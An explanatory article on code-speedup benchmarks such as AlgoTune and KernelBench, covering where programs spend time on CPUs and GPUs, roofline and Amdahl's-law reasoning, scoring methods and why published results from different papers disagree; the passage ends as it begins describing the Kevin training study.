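# Code-speedup benchmarks: AlgoTune, KernelBench and the measurement of runtime gains

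## What makes code faster, and what limits it?

In a code-speedup benchmark, a language model receives a working program and must write a faster one that returns the same results. The score is a ratio of two runtimes. Two examples are AlgoTune, whose tasks are numerical routines, and KernelBench, whose tasks run on graphics processors (GPUs). Reported gains on them range from a few per cent to several hundredfold. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know roughly where a program spends its time and how much of that time could be saved.

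One KernelBench task is the single line `torch.diag(A) @ B` in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. It takes a list of numbers A, builds a square matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and multiplies that matrix by B. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row of B by one number, so nearly all of the work in the full multiplication is multiplying by zero. Several models produced a kernel (a program that runs one operation, or several combined, on a GPU) that never builds the diagonal matrix. Each of its threads multiplies one entry of B by the entry of A for that row. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a time of 2.83 milliseconds for the PyTorch line and 0.221 milliseconds for one such kernel. The speedup, which is the old time divided by the new, is about 13x. A speedup below 1x means the new program is slower.

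The PyTorch code defines the correct output and also supplies the baseline runtime, which is divided by the kernel's runtime to give the speedup. The baseline runtime can change while the correct output stays the same. On a convolution task (sliding a small filter over an image), Ouyang and colleagues ran the PyTorch code in two ways, which took 0.47 and 1.34 milliseconds. The best kernel from the model DeepSeek-R1 took 1.13 milliseconds, which is a speedup of 1.19x against the slower baseline but 0.42x against the faster one.

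The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's post *KernelBench* gives several practical reasons why evaluators like such tasks. A script can do all the marking by running both programs on random inputs, comparing their outputs and timing them, so nobody has to write model answers. Faster kernels are also worth money. The post cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone uses over half a million kilowatt-hours a day; if a 5% speedup cut that by 5%, it would save about 25,000 kilowatt-hours daily. And unlike a quiz question, a task scored on runtime can still measure progress after every model solves it, because runtimes can keep falling until they reach the hardware's limit. However, even if a benchmark sets no maximum score, each task has a shortest possible runtime on a given chip, and on some tasks the baseline is already close to it.

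### Where the time goes on a CPU

A program's runtime is roughly the number of steps times the time per step, and the time per step can vary enormously. FastCode's *mxm demo*, a set of slides on performance engineering, presents a series of rewrites of a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The textbook method needs about 137 billion multiplications and additions, and all of the versions below perform them.

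| Version | Runtime (seconds) | Gain over the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Python, three nested loops | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8x |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1x |
| C, loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5x |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3x |
| Loops spread over all cores | 3.04 | 18x |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3x |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9x |

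From six hours to under a second is a speedup of about 30,000x, and the arithmetic never changed.

The first gains come from removing interpreter overhead. In a program with billions of multiplications, Python looks up the objects' types and picks the matching routine before each one. A C compiler does this once, before the program runs.

Reordering the loops helps because it makes better use of caches, the small fast memories between the processor and main memory. According to lecture notes from UC Riverside, the machine fetches memory in lines of 64 bytes, which hold eight double-precision numbers, and its caches range from 32 kilobytes next to each core to 25 megabytes shared between cores. The original inner loop goes down a column of the second matrix. Since the matrix is stored row by row, the loop uses one number from each line it fetches and often has to fetch the same line again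 later. The reordered loop goes along the rows and uses all eight. Divide-and-conquer also improves cache use by cutting the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in cache while the processor reuses them. Vector instructions, the last entry, apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Even the 0.70-second version reaches only 23% of the machine's peak arithmetic rate. Few programmers go further by hand, because specialists already have. BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) is a standard set of routines for vectors and matrices, and chip makers ship versions tuned to their own processors. Slides from MIT repeat the multiplication on a newer and larger machine. Code that relies on the compiler for vector instructions takes 0.82 seconds there, at 3.6% of peak. An expert's version with handwritten vector instructions takes 0.052 seconds, and a one-line call to Intel's oneMKL library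 takes 0.061, less than a fifth longer. A model can therefore speed up code by a factor of thousands by replacing a Python loop with such a call, without any insight into the problem itself.

The diagonal product differs because the new program does fewer operations, which engineers call an algorithmic gain. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 137 billion operations and the row scaling takes 17 million, about 8,000 times fewer. Yet the measured speedup was 13x, because of how GPUs use their time.

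### Where the time goes on a GPU

A GPU has many arithmetic units, but its main memory often can't supply data fast enough to keep them busy. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes the A100, a widely used model with 108 processors that work in parallel, a 40-megabyte cache that they share, and 80 gigabytes of main memory that delivers up to 2,039 gigabytes per second. Each processor also has its own small memory, which is faster than the shared cache and lets the processor's threads exchange results. On an older card, the V100, the shared cache supplies data more than three times as fast as main memory.

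The CPU sends work to the GPU by launching kernels, and the GPU splits each kernel into blocks of threads and distributes them among its processors. Each launch takes a small fixed time whatever the size of the job, so a program made of many tiny kernels may spend longer on launches than on arithmetic. Speed also depends on how evenly the blocks divide among the processors. NVIDIA gives the example of 12 equal blocks on a GPU with 8 processors that each hold one block at a time. The first eight blocks run together, then the remaining four run while half of the processors are idle. Choosing a better block size is a typical example of micro-tuning, which means adjusting how the same steps run.

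Recent NVIDIA cards also contain Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices, for example 4 by 4, instead of single numbers. They are far faster than the general-purpose units, but they can only do work that takes the form of a matrix product, so they don't speed up a task like adding two lists of numbers.

### The roofline model

How fast a kernel can possibly run depends on how much arithmetic it does for each byte that it moves. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put this into one formula:

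attainable rate = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Only bytes that travel to and from main memory count, not data that the chip finds in its caches. Plotted against operations per byte, the formula gives a slope that turns into a flat line, hence the name. A kernel under the slope is memory-bound, which means that it runs only as fast as data arrives and faster arithmetic would not help. A kernel under the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet where operations per byte equal the peak rate divided by the bandwidth.

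Modular's *Understanding GPU Performance* gives the A100's peak rate for ordinary 32-bit numbers (FP32), without Tensor Cores, as 19.5 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by the card's memory bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second gives a turning point of about 9.6 operations per byte.

ReLU is a function that neural networks apply to every number separately. It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For each number, the kernel reads four bytes, does one comparison and writes four bytes, or 0.125 operations per byte. By the formula, it can reach at most 255 billion operations per second, which is 1.3% of the peak. On a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, moving the 134 megabytes takes at least 66 microseconds, while the comparisons alone would take less than one, so improving the arithmetic can't make this kernel noticeably faster.

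Multiplying two matrices of that size takes 137 billion operations. If the kernel reads each input once and writes the output once, it moves 201 megabytes, so it performs about 680 operations per byte and lies far out on the flat part. Moving the data takes 0.1 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 7. The ratio of operations to bytes grows with the size of the matrices, because the operations increase with the cube of the side and the bytes only with the square. The ratio also depends on the matrices' shape. NVIDIA calculates that one layer of a neural network with 16-bit numbers performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 inputs together, which makes it compute-bound, but only 1 when it processes a single input, which makes it memory-bound.

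This explains the diagonal product. The new kernel skipped the multiplications by zero, which turned a compute-bound job into a memory-bound one, where the number of operations hardly matters. Ouyang and colleagues used an NVIDIA L40S, whose memory delivers 864 gigabytes per second. That card needs at least 0.155 milliseconds to read and write a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If the benchmark's matrices are about that large, the 0.221-millisecond kernel can't be made much faster.

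The formula gives an upper bound, and a kernel can fall far short of it. The bound assumes that the kernel reads each input from memory only once. In a simple matrix multiplication kernel, each thread computes one entry of the output by reading a whole row and a whole column, so the kernel fetches the same numbers repeatedly unless they happen to be in a cache. Tiling reduces this repetition by having a group of threads load a block of each matrix into fast on-chip memory and reuse it there. When Ouyang and colleagues added an example of tiling to the prompt for OpenAI's o1, the running time of its kernel for a standard matrix multiplication fell from 3.39 to 2.46 milliseconds. PyTorch takes 0.397 milliseconds using cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source BLAS library for its GPUs, which has been tuned for years.

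The model doesn't apply to very small jobs. NVIDIA points out that a single thread that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations should count as compute-bound, but it leaves nearly the whole GPU idle and spends its time waiting for each step to finish before starting the next.

### Fusion

When memory traffic is the bottleneck, code runs faster if it moves less data. By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, which launches a separate kernel for each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Each kernel reads its input from main memory and writes its result back, even when only the next kernel uses that result. Fusion combines several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results on the chip.

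GELU, another function that networks apply number by number, shows how much this can save. Its usual approximation involves powers, sums and a hyperbolic tangent. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) count seven separate kernels when PyTorch runs this formula in eager mode. GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that reads each number once, does all the arithmetic and writes the result. They estimate that this cuts memory traffic about sevenfold, and the kernel also loads four numbers at a time. They measured a speedup of 8.5x, although the calculation for each number is the same as before.

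PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, can also fuse operations. It examines the whole program and combines operations by fixed rules. Compiling takes time on the first run, but Ouyang and colleagues leave that time out of their timings. torch.compile is usually faster than eager mode on programs with several operations, but it can be slower on small single operations because the compiled program carries some overhead each time it runs. In the baselines for the convolution task, for example, eager mode took 0.47 milliseconds and torch.compile took 1.34.

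### Number formats

Fusion does little for a large matrix multiplication because it is compute-bound. The quickest gain there comes from using less precise numbers. A computer stores a fractional number as a sign, an exponent, which sets the range, and a mantissa, which sets the precision. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. TF32 keeps the 8 exponent bits but cuts the mantissa to 10, for a total of 19 bits including the sign. BF16 also has 8 exponent bits, but only 7 mantissa bits. Rounding a number to FP32 changes it by at most about one part in 17 million, compared with about one in 2,000 for TF32 and one in 250 for BF16.

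In exchange, the Tensor Cores multiply these formats much faster. The A100's peak for TF32 is 156 trillion operations per second, eight times its ordinary FP32 rate, and NVIDIA lists a BF16 peak twice as high. The multiplication that needed at least 7 milliseconds in FP32 could take as little as 0.88 milliseconds in TF32 and 0.44 in BF16.

NVIDIA explains that TF32 exists only inside the Tensor Cores. Numbers stay in memory as full 32-bit values, and the hardware shortens them just before a matrix multiplication or convolution, then adds up the products in FP32. TF32 therefore saves no memory traffic and does not speed up ReLU or GELU. BF16 is also a storage format and takes half the bytes of FP32, so it helps memory-bound kernels as well. One line of PyTorch code turns on TF32 for matrix products. On tasks where matrix products take most of the time, a kernel that uses TF32 will look several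 times faster than a baseline that does not.

### Amdahl's law

Most programs consist of several parts, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as they were. Amdahl's law gives the result. If a part takes a share f of the runtime and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds, 8 of them on a matrix multiplication that cuBLAS already performs about as fast as the chip allows. A model can fuse and tune the other operations, but even if it eliminated them, the program would still take 8 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.25x. An infinitely fast multiplication would give 5x. Slides from NVIDIA show a network in which the convolutions become six times as fast but the whole network becomes less than twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the convolutions must have taken less than 60% of the original running time.

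Speeding up one part of a program changes each part's share of the runtime. If TF32 cuts those 8 milliseconds to 1, the program takes 3 milliseconds, and everything else accounts for 2 of them. Removing everything else would now give a 3x speedup, so fusion that was hardly worth the trouble in FP32 becomes the main optimization left.

Zhang and colleagues use this reasoning on a KernelBench task that follows a matrix multiplication with four lighter operations. They estimate that the multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds in TF32 and the other operations 0.15, which limits the speedup from fusing those operations to 1.19x. In BF16, they estimate about 0.4 milliseconds for the multiplication, which raises the limit to 1.38x. Yet they report a measured BF16 speedup of 1.70x, which exceeds that limit. Both programs use cuBLAS for the multiplication, so the rough timing estimates are probably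 inaccurate.

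## How does AlgoTune test numerical routines?

Ori Press and colleagues introduced AlgoTune in 2025 to test whether language models can speed up general-purpose numerical programs. Its 154 tasks run on a CPU and include compressing data with gzip, encrypting it with AES, factorizing matrices and solving convex optimization problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, experts in mathematics, physics, computer science and machine learning contributed the tasks.

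AlgoTune's reference implementations come from popular Python libraries, such as SciPy for scientific computing, scikit-learn for machine learning and CVXPY for convex optimization. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains models on a larger collection of optimization tasks, describes the references for several tasks with the same names as AlgoTune's. The reference for finding the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix uses LAPACK, a standard collection of compiled linear algebra routines, and the one for the ChaCha20 cipher uses a cryptography library. A model can't speed up such tasks a thousandfold by replacing a Python loop, because the slow part already runs as compiled code.

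### What a task contains

An AlgoTune task needs code that generates random problem instances, a solver that serves as the reference, and code that decides whether an answer is acceptable. *RL4RLA* (2026), a paper on discovering linear algebra algorithms, added five of its own tasks with this structure to AlgoTune's software.

Four of the five tasks are least-squares problems. Given a matrix A with 10,000 rows and 50 columns and a vector b, the program must find the vector x that brings Ax as close as possible to b. The reference calls SciPy's `lstsq`. However, the check doesn't compare the new x with SciPy's x. It accepts any x for which

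‖Ax − b‖ / ‖b‖ < 0.01

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The fifth task is a logistic regression, and there the check accepts any answer that brings the prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, below 0.5.

Checking whether an answer is valid makes sense when a problem has several good answers, or when a slightly less exact one would do. Other tasks have only one right output, and the check has to compare numbers. In both cases, a program only has to pass on the instances that the generator produces. On three of the least-squares tasks, the model took a shortcut by multiplying both sides by the transpose of A, which leaves a system of only 50 equations, and solving that with a Cholesky factorization. *RL4RLA* warns that this is a poor choice for ill-conditioned matrices, where small rounding errors can grow into large errors in x. The tasks did not include such matrices, so the program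 passed.

### The search loop

AlgoTune comes with AlgoTuner, a harness that lets a model revise its program repeatedly, using what it learned from earlier attempts. According to Epoch AI, the model edits the code, runs it, profiles it to find the slow parts, and checks the output against held-out tests. Each task has a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the harness keeps the fastest version that passed the checks. *RL4RLA*, for example, gave GPT-4o 20 iterations per task.

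*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which brings many benchmarks into a common framework, describes how its version of AlgoTune measures speed. Each task has 100 problem instances, and the harness takes ten timings of each, using at most 8 CPUs and 16 gigabytes of memory. It interleaves the timings of the baseline and the new solution, so that a temporary slowdown of the machine should affect both. To test their version, the Harbor developers submitted the baseline as if it were a new solution and confirmed that the measured speedup was close to 1.0x.

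### Two tasks from reference to score

In the task `convolve2d_full_fill`, a program convolves two matrices. It slides the smaller matrix (the filter) across the larger one, multiplying the overlapping entries and adding up the products at each position. "Full" means that the output includes positions where the matrices overlap only partly, and "fill" means that everything beyond the edge counts as zero. The reference implementation calls SciPy's `convolve2d`.

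*DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) uses this task to test a method of searching for better programs. The paper's larger matrix is 30n by 30n, where n sets the problem size. A new program counts as correct if its relative error is below one in a million. The SciPy call also serves as the baseline.

A program can compute the convolution faster with Fourier transforms than by sliding the filter across the larger matrix. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into an entry-by-entry multiplication, so the program can transform both matrices, multiply them and transform the result back. With n = 10, the larger matrix is 300 by 300. If the filter is 80 by 80, the direct sliding method takes about 1.15 billion multiplications and additions. The Fourier method, which uses three fast Fourier transforms and one entry-by-entry multiplication, takes roughly 40 million, about 30 times fewer. If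 both matrices double in width and height, the direct method needs 16 times as many operations, while the Fourier method needs a little over 4 times as many. The speedup on this task therefore depends heavily on the n that the benchmark uses.

In experiments by Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *SEDIMA*, five models reached speedups between 46x and 185x on this task.

The same paper follows a search on a second task, in which a company must choose which facilities to open and which customers each one will serve. Each facility has a fixed opening cost and a limited capacity, and each delivery has a cost. One program in the search passed the problem to CBC, a general solver for problems with yes-or-no decisions, and ran 2.36x as fast as the reference. The next version used CP-SAT, a solver that suits models made up almost entirely of such decisions. It also replaced the equations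 that assign each customer to one facility with a built-in "exactly one" rule. Since CP-SAT works only with whole numbers, the program multiplied all costs, demands and capacities by a million and dropped any remaining fraction. This version ran 3.99x as fast as the reference and 1.69x as fast as the CBC version.

But the CBC version returns a plan only after proving that no cheaper one exists, while the CP-SAT version stops after at most 30 seconds, even if it has not proved that its plan is the best. Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the gain, and they recommend comparing the costs of the plans and counting how often CP-SAT finishes its proof. Checking only that every customer has a facility with enough capacity would miss the difference.

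### What models have scored

AlgoTune's headline score is the harmonic mean of the speedups on all tasks:

score = number of tasks / sum of (1 / speedup)

This keeps a few enormous speedups from dominating the result.

Abaskohi and colleagues report results for all 154 tasks, using two open-source search programs, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, instead of AlgoTuner. Both programs maintain a population of candidate programs, ask a model to modify a promising one, time the result and keep the best. Each search ran for 100 steps, with one new candidate per step. The searches used only a public set of test cases, and the final scores come from a private set. They ran every search with and without SEDIMA, a memory that stores lessons from earlier searches on other problems and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt.

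| Model | OpenEvolve | OpenEvolve with memory | ShinkaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.83 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 1.69 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.59 |

Every score in the table comes from a single run, so small differences between models may be luck. The benefit of the memory is also small, between 0.07 and 0.11, but it appeared in all ten comparisons. It also held in a control experiment on the first 20 tasks, with three runs per model, where searches averaged 1.61x without memory, 1.62x with randomly chosen lessons and 1.69x with relevant lessons. However, 100 steps with memory require more model calls than 100 steps without it.

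GPT-5.4 with OpenEvolve and the memory scored 1.56x, but its speedups varied so widely across tasks that this score does not describe a typical one. The median speedup was about 1.4x. Of the 154 tasks, 54 had speedups of 1.10x or less and 16 had speedups above 10x. The largest was 88x on `lp_mdp`, a decision-planning problem that the reference solves as a linear program. Gemini 3 Pro with ShinkaEvolve reached 320x on the same task. The ordinary average of GPT-5.4's speedups would be 4.9x.

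The tasks with no gain often had little room for improvement. No model sped up SHA-256 hashing, and speedups on matrix multiplication ranged from 1.01x to 1.04x, as expected if the reference already calls a tuned BLAS library. No task has a speedup below 1.00x, which is unsurprising because a search that starts from a working program can always fall back on it.

Without the memory, the models needed between 71 and 90 of the 100 OpenEvolve steps to reach their best score. They were still improving late in the search, so a larger step budget would probably have raised their scores.

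### Why scores from different papers don't match

Epoch AI takes its AlgoTune results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Scores from OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve with 100 steps aren't comparable to results from AlgoTuner, even for the same model, because the model gets different feedback and a different budget.

Other papers from 2026 use only part of the suite. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses eight tasks to test a search method that automatically determines when to stop. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Epoch AI, uses twelve to test a search system.

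| Study | Tasks | Budget per task | Runs | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDIMA, Abaskohi and colleagues | 154 | 100 candidate programs | One | Harmonic mean speedup |
| SMCEvolve, Jiang and colleagues | 8 | 288 to 480 model calls | Best of three | Speedup on each task |
| EPOCH, Guo and colleagues | 12 | 48 model calls | Mean of three | Normalized score |
| DeltaEvolve, Jiang and colleagues | 1 | About 350,000 to 520,000 tokens | Best of three | Score from the search program |

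The last two rows can't be converted into speedups. DeltaEvolve's best score on the convolution task, 0.91, doesn't show how many times faster than SciPy the program ran.

SMCEvolve and SEDIMA both report speedups, and all eight SMCEvolve tasks also appear in SEDIMA's results, yet the figures are far apart:

| Task | SMCEvolve | SEDIMA, range over five models and two search programs |
|---|---|---|
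| `affine_transform_2d` | 4.7x | 1.0x |
| `fft_convolution` | 19.9x | 1.0x |
| `lu_factorization` | 6.2x | 1.0x to 1.2x |
| `psd_cone_projection` | 45.8x | 3.2x to 11.2x |
| `convolve2d_full_fill` | 11.6x | 46x to 185x |

SMCEvolve's harmonic mean speedup across all eight tasks is about 5.0x, compared with 1.7x for SEDIMA's strongest combination, Gemini 3 Pro with ShinkaEvolve.

Some of this gap must come from the set-up. SMCEvolve had several times as many model calls, and taking the best of three runs favours lucky ones. But it used GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller than most of the models in SEDIMA, and extra calls can't explain why it did much better on some tasks but much worse on `convolve2d_full_fill`. I suspect the two teams timed their programs on inputs of different sizes or on different machines, but neither paper gives enough detail to confirm this.

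The scoring code can differ as well. *SemRep* (2026), which trains models to transform code, reports a speedup of 7.28x on AlgoTune's minimum spanning tree task, which is to connect all points of a network at the lowest total cost. The search started with a program that used NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, found a faster algorithm at 6.13x, and then made smaller changes to memory access and function calls. This result can't be fairly compared with SEDIMA's speedups of 1.8x to 6.5x on the same task, because *SemRep* replaced the evaluator's composite score with one that measures relative speed. Comparisons within *SemRep* are fair because it re-evaluated the other methods under the new score.

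Even within one paper, the size of a lead can depend on the test inputs. During development, EPOCH scored 0.65 on its twelve tasks, against 0.53 for AdaEvolve, the best of its four rivals. Guo and colleagues then froze the final programs and ran them on 32 official test inputs that the search had not used. This second test covered only seven of the tasks, and EPOCH's average lead over AdaEvolve fell to 0.04. The smaller set of tasks may explain part of the drop. On one of the seven, which splits a matrix into two factors without negative entries, EPOCH trailed AdaEvolve by 0.27.

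## How does KernelBench test GPU kernels?

Ouyang and colleagues, at Stanford and Princeton, released KernelBench in February 2025. Its tasks come from neural networks, and a language model has to replace some or all of a task's PyTorch operations with faster kernels.

### The tasks

A task is a short Python file that defines a class named `Model`. Its `forward` function contains the PyTorch operations, and its `__init__` function sets up whatever they need, such as a layer's weights. Two helper functions generate the inputs and the settings. The language model must return a class named `ModelNew` that accepts the same inputs and gives the same outputs.

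One task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The values in the matrices change from run to run, but the shapes are fixed and given in the prompt, so a model can write a kernel for exactly these sizes. The shape matters a great deal here because the output has only 65,536 entries, each a sum of 131,072 products. The sample answer that Ouyang and colleagues print assigns each entry to a single thread, which is too few threads to fill a large GPU. A better kernel would split each sum among many threads and then add the partial sums.

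The prompt includes one example, a kernel that adds two arrays, and lets the model choose which operations to replace. The model can therefore leave a large matrix multiplication to cuBLAS and rewrite only the lighter operations around it. The benchmark allows any programming language, but most kernels use CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for GPUs, or Triton, a Python-like language whose compiler handles many low-level details.

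The 250 tasks fall into three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a loss function. PyTorch already runs many of these with kernels that specialists have tuned, which leaves little to gain.
- Level 2 has 100 chains of three to six operations, for example a convolution followed by a ReLU and an addition. Here a model can gain time through fusion.
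- Level 3 has 50 complete architectures, such as the image classifier AlexNet and a small GPT. The model has to work out which of the many operations are worth rewriting.

A fourth level contains 20 language models from the Hugging Face library, but Ouyang and colleagues did not report scores for it.

### Checking and timing

The harness runs `Model` and `ModelNew` on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. If any pair of outputs differs by more than the tolerance, the kernel fails.

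To find out whether five sets of random inputs are enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 sets each. The 50 kernels that passed the first five sets also passed the other 95. Another 19 gave wrong values every time, and the remaining 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. Testing on five sets therefore found every faulty kernel that testing on 100 did, but all the inputs came from the same random generator, so kernels that passed could still fail on unusual values.

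If a kernel passes, the harness runs it three times to warm up the GPU and then times 100 further runs. It does the same for the PyTorch code, with no other program on the GPU, and computes the speedup from the two averages. The standard deviation of the 100 timings stayed below 3% of the average.

### The fast_p score

KernelBench's main score combines correctness and speed:

fast_p = number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p / number of tasks

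Suppose a model attempts five tasks, with these made-up results:

| Task | PyTorch (ms) | New kernel (ms) | Output | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 2.0 | correct | 3.0x |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | correct | 1.2x |
| C | 2.0 | 2.5 | correct | 0.8x |
| D | 4.0 | 10.0 | correct | 0.4x |
| E | 5.0 | 1.0 | wrong | none |

Four of the five kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 80%. Of those four, only A and B are faster than PyTorch, so fast_1 is 40%, and only A is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%. Task E's kernel ran in a fifth of PyTorch's time, but it doesn't count toward any of the scores because it is incorrect.

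fast_1 counts a correct kernel the same at a 1.01x speedup as at 300x, so a single extreme speedup can't distort the score, but the score also doesn't measure how much time the kernels save. When a model gets several attempts at a task, the task counts if any one attempt is both correct and fast enough.

### The first results

Ouyang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task and timed the kernels on an L40S. The table shows the share of tasks on which the kernel was correct and faster than eager PyTorch.

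| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 0% | 2% |

Across all 250 tasks, R1 beat PyTorch on 49, just under 20%, and o1 on 40. Most attempts failed to produce a correct kernel. The two reasoning models, R1 and o1, got fewer than 55% of their kernels wrong, compared with more than 70% for the others, mainly because more of their kernels compiled and ran. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that models were trained on too little CUDA, which makes up only 0.073% of a popular collection of open-source code.

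More attempts helped a lot on some tasks. With 100 independent attempts per task, DeepSeek V3's fast_1 on Level 2 rose from 4% to 37%. But on 34 convolution tasks in Level 1, none of its attempts were correct.

In another experiment, the models revised their kernels over ten rounds. R1's fast_1 depended on what it saw before each revision:

| Information given to R1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
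|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Its previous kernel | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| Also error messages and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| Also a timing profile | 43% | 72% | 18% |

Since the best of ten kernels counts, the score would probably rise even without useful feedback. The second row gives an idea of how much. On Level 2, revision without test results accounts for 8 of the 36 percentage points R1 gained, and feedback accounts for the other 28. Weaker models couldn't always use the feedback. DeepSeek V3 reached 6% on Level 2 with all three kinds of information, but 14% with ten independent attempts.

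### METR's re-run

*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, also from February 2025, tests whether a better search would produce faster kernels with the same models. It comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. METR's program, KernelAgent, runs eight attempts at once. Whenever one finishes, it picks an earlier kernel or the reference implementation, based partly on their speedups, and asks the model to improve on it. Most models got 300 attempts per task, while o1 got 40 because it cost eight times as much. METR also gave the models documentation for CUDA and Triton.

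METR reports the geometric mean of the speedups, which for n tasks is the nth root of their product. It keeps the fastest kernel for each task and counts the task as 1x if no kernel beats the reference implementation, so the score can never fall below 1x. The five made-up tasks above would score 1.29x, because C, D and E would each count as 1x.

The fastest kernels that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 produced in the original KernelBench experiments gave a score of 1.05x. With KernelAgent, the same three models reached 1.81x. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81x on its own, and the best kernels from all models together reached 2.01x. Because the three models were the same in both cases, the rise from 1.05x to 1.81x must come from the search, the prompts and the larger budget.

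That budget was up to $35 per task, compared with about $1 in the original experiments, and scores were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. METR estimates that optimizing a program with o3-mini pays for itself once the program has run for 27 hours on an H100. METR withheld KernelAgent to avoid helping others speed up AI development, so outsiders can't measure how much each ingredient contributed.

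METR also removed 45 of the 250 tasks, mostly because their outputs were close to zero or barely depended on the inputs, and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. It left out Level 4, whose task files only load a model from a library and don't show the code that needs optimizing.

METR cautions against overinterpreting the gains. The PyTorch code in KernelBench is far simpler than what large AI companies run. KernelAgent also failed when METR asked it to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel for the attention step in language models, to new constraints.

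### Version 0.1

*KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab from later in 2025, repairs many of the tasks that METR had rejected. The lab counts 43 rejected tasks, two fewer than METR. One Level 2 task averaged all its numbers into one and then applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Since the list had only one entry, the output was always 1. Other tasks ran recurrent networks that kept their internal state from one call to the next. These networks now take the state as an input and return it as an output.

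Some faulty tasks remain in use. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated newer models in 2026, they excluded three Level 2 tasks because their output is zero for every input.

The lab also resized the tasks in Levels 1 and 2, aiming for runtimes of 1 to 15 milliseconds. On an H100, dozens of these tasks had finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could dominate the runtime. The ReLU task, for example, took 13 microseconds. If launching the kernel took 5 of those, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 9 microseconds in total, a speedup of only 1.4x. With the larger input, the task takes 6,970 microseconds, and the same improvement would give a speedup of almost exactly 2x.

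Larger tasks should also make torch.compile harder to beat on Level 1. In the original results, R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12% of these tasks but torch.compile on 38%, because torch.compile's overhead was large relative to such short runtimes. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable.

The lab added a function called `rand_mix` to test kernels on more varied numbers. It can draw inputs from several distributions, including one that produces more extreme values and two that produce only positive numbers. It is optional, so a published score doesn't imply that the kernels passed this test.

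Finally, the lab gives a rule for spotting impossible speedups, which turns the roofline formula into a minimum runtime. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100:

- The arithmetic takes at least 137 billion operations / 990 trillion per second = 0.138 milliseconds.
- Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, at 3.35 terabytes per second.

Any time below 0.138 milliseconds, the larger of the two limits, means that something is wrong. A time above that limit doesn't prove that the kernel did all the work, because a kernel can skip part of it and still be slow. If a kernel is allowed to convert its inputs to a less precise format, the limit has to be calculated from that format's peak rate.

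The UK AI Security Institute has added version 0.1 of KernelBench, by Ouyang and colleagues, to its evaluation software, Inspect. By default, the Inspect version still checks each kernel on five sets of inputs and times it over 100 runs. In this version, GPT-4o wrote correct kernels for 30%, 7% and 6% of tasks in levels 1, 2 and 3, close to the 30%, 8% and 8% that the institute lists for the original implementation.

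### Kevin

Developers can train a model to write kernels instead of building a better search around it. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) did this with QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They trained the model on 180 of the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, and tested it on the other 20 and on 80 new tasks of the same kind.

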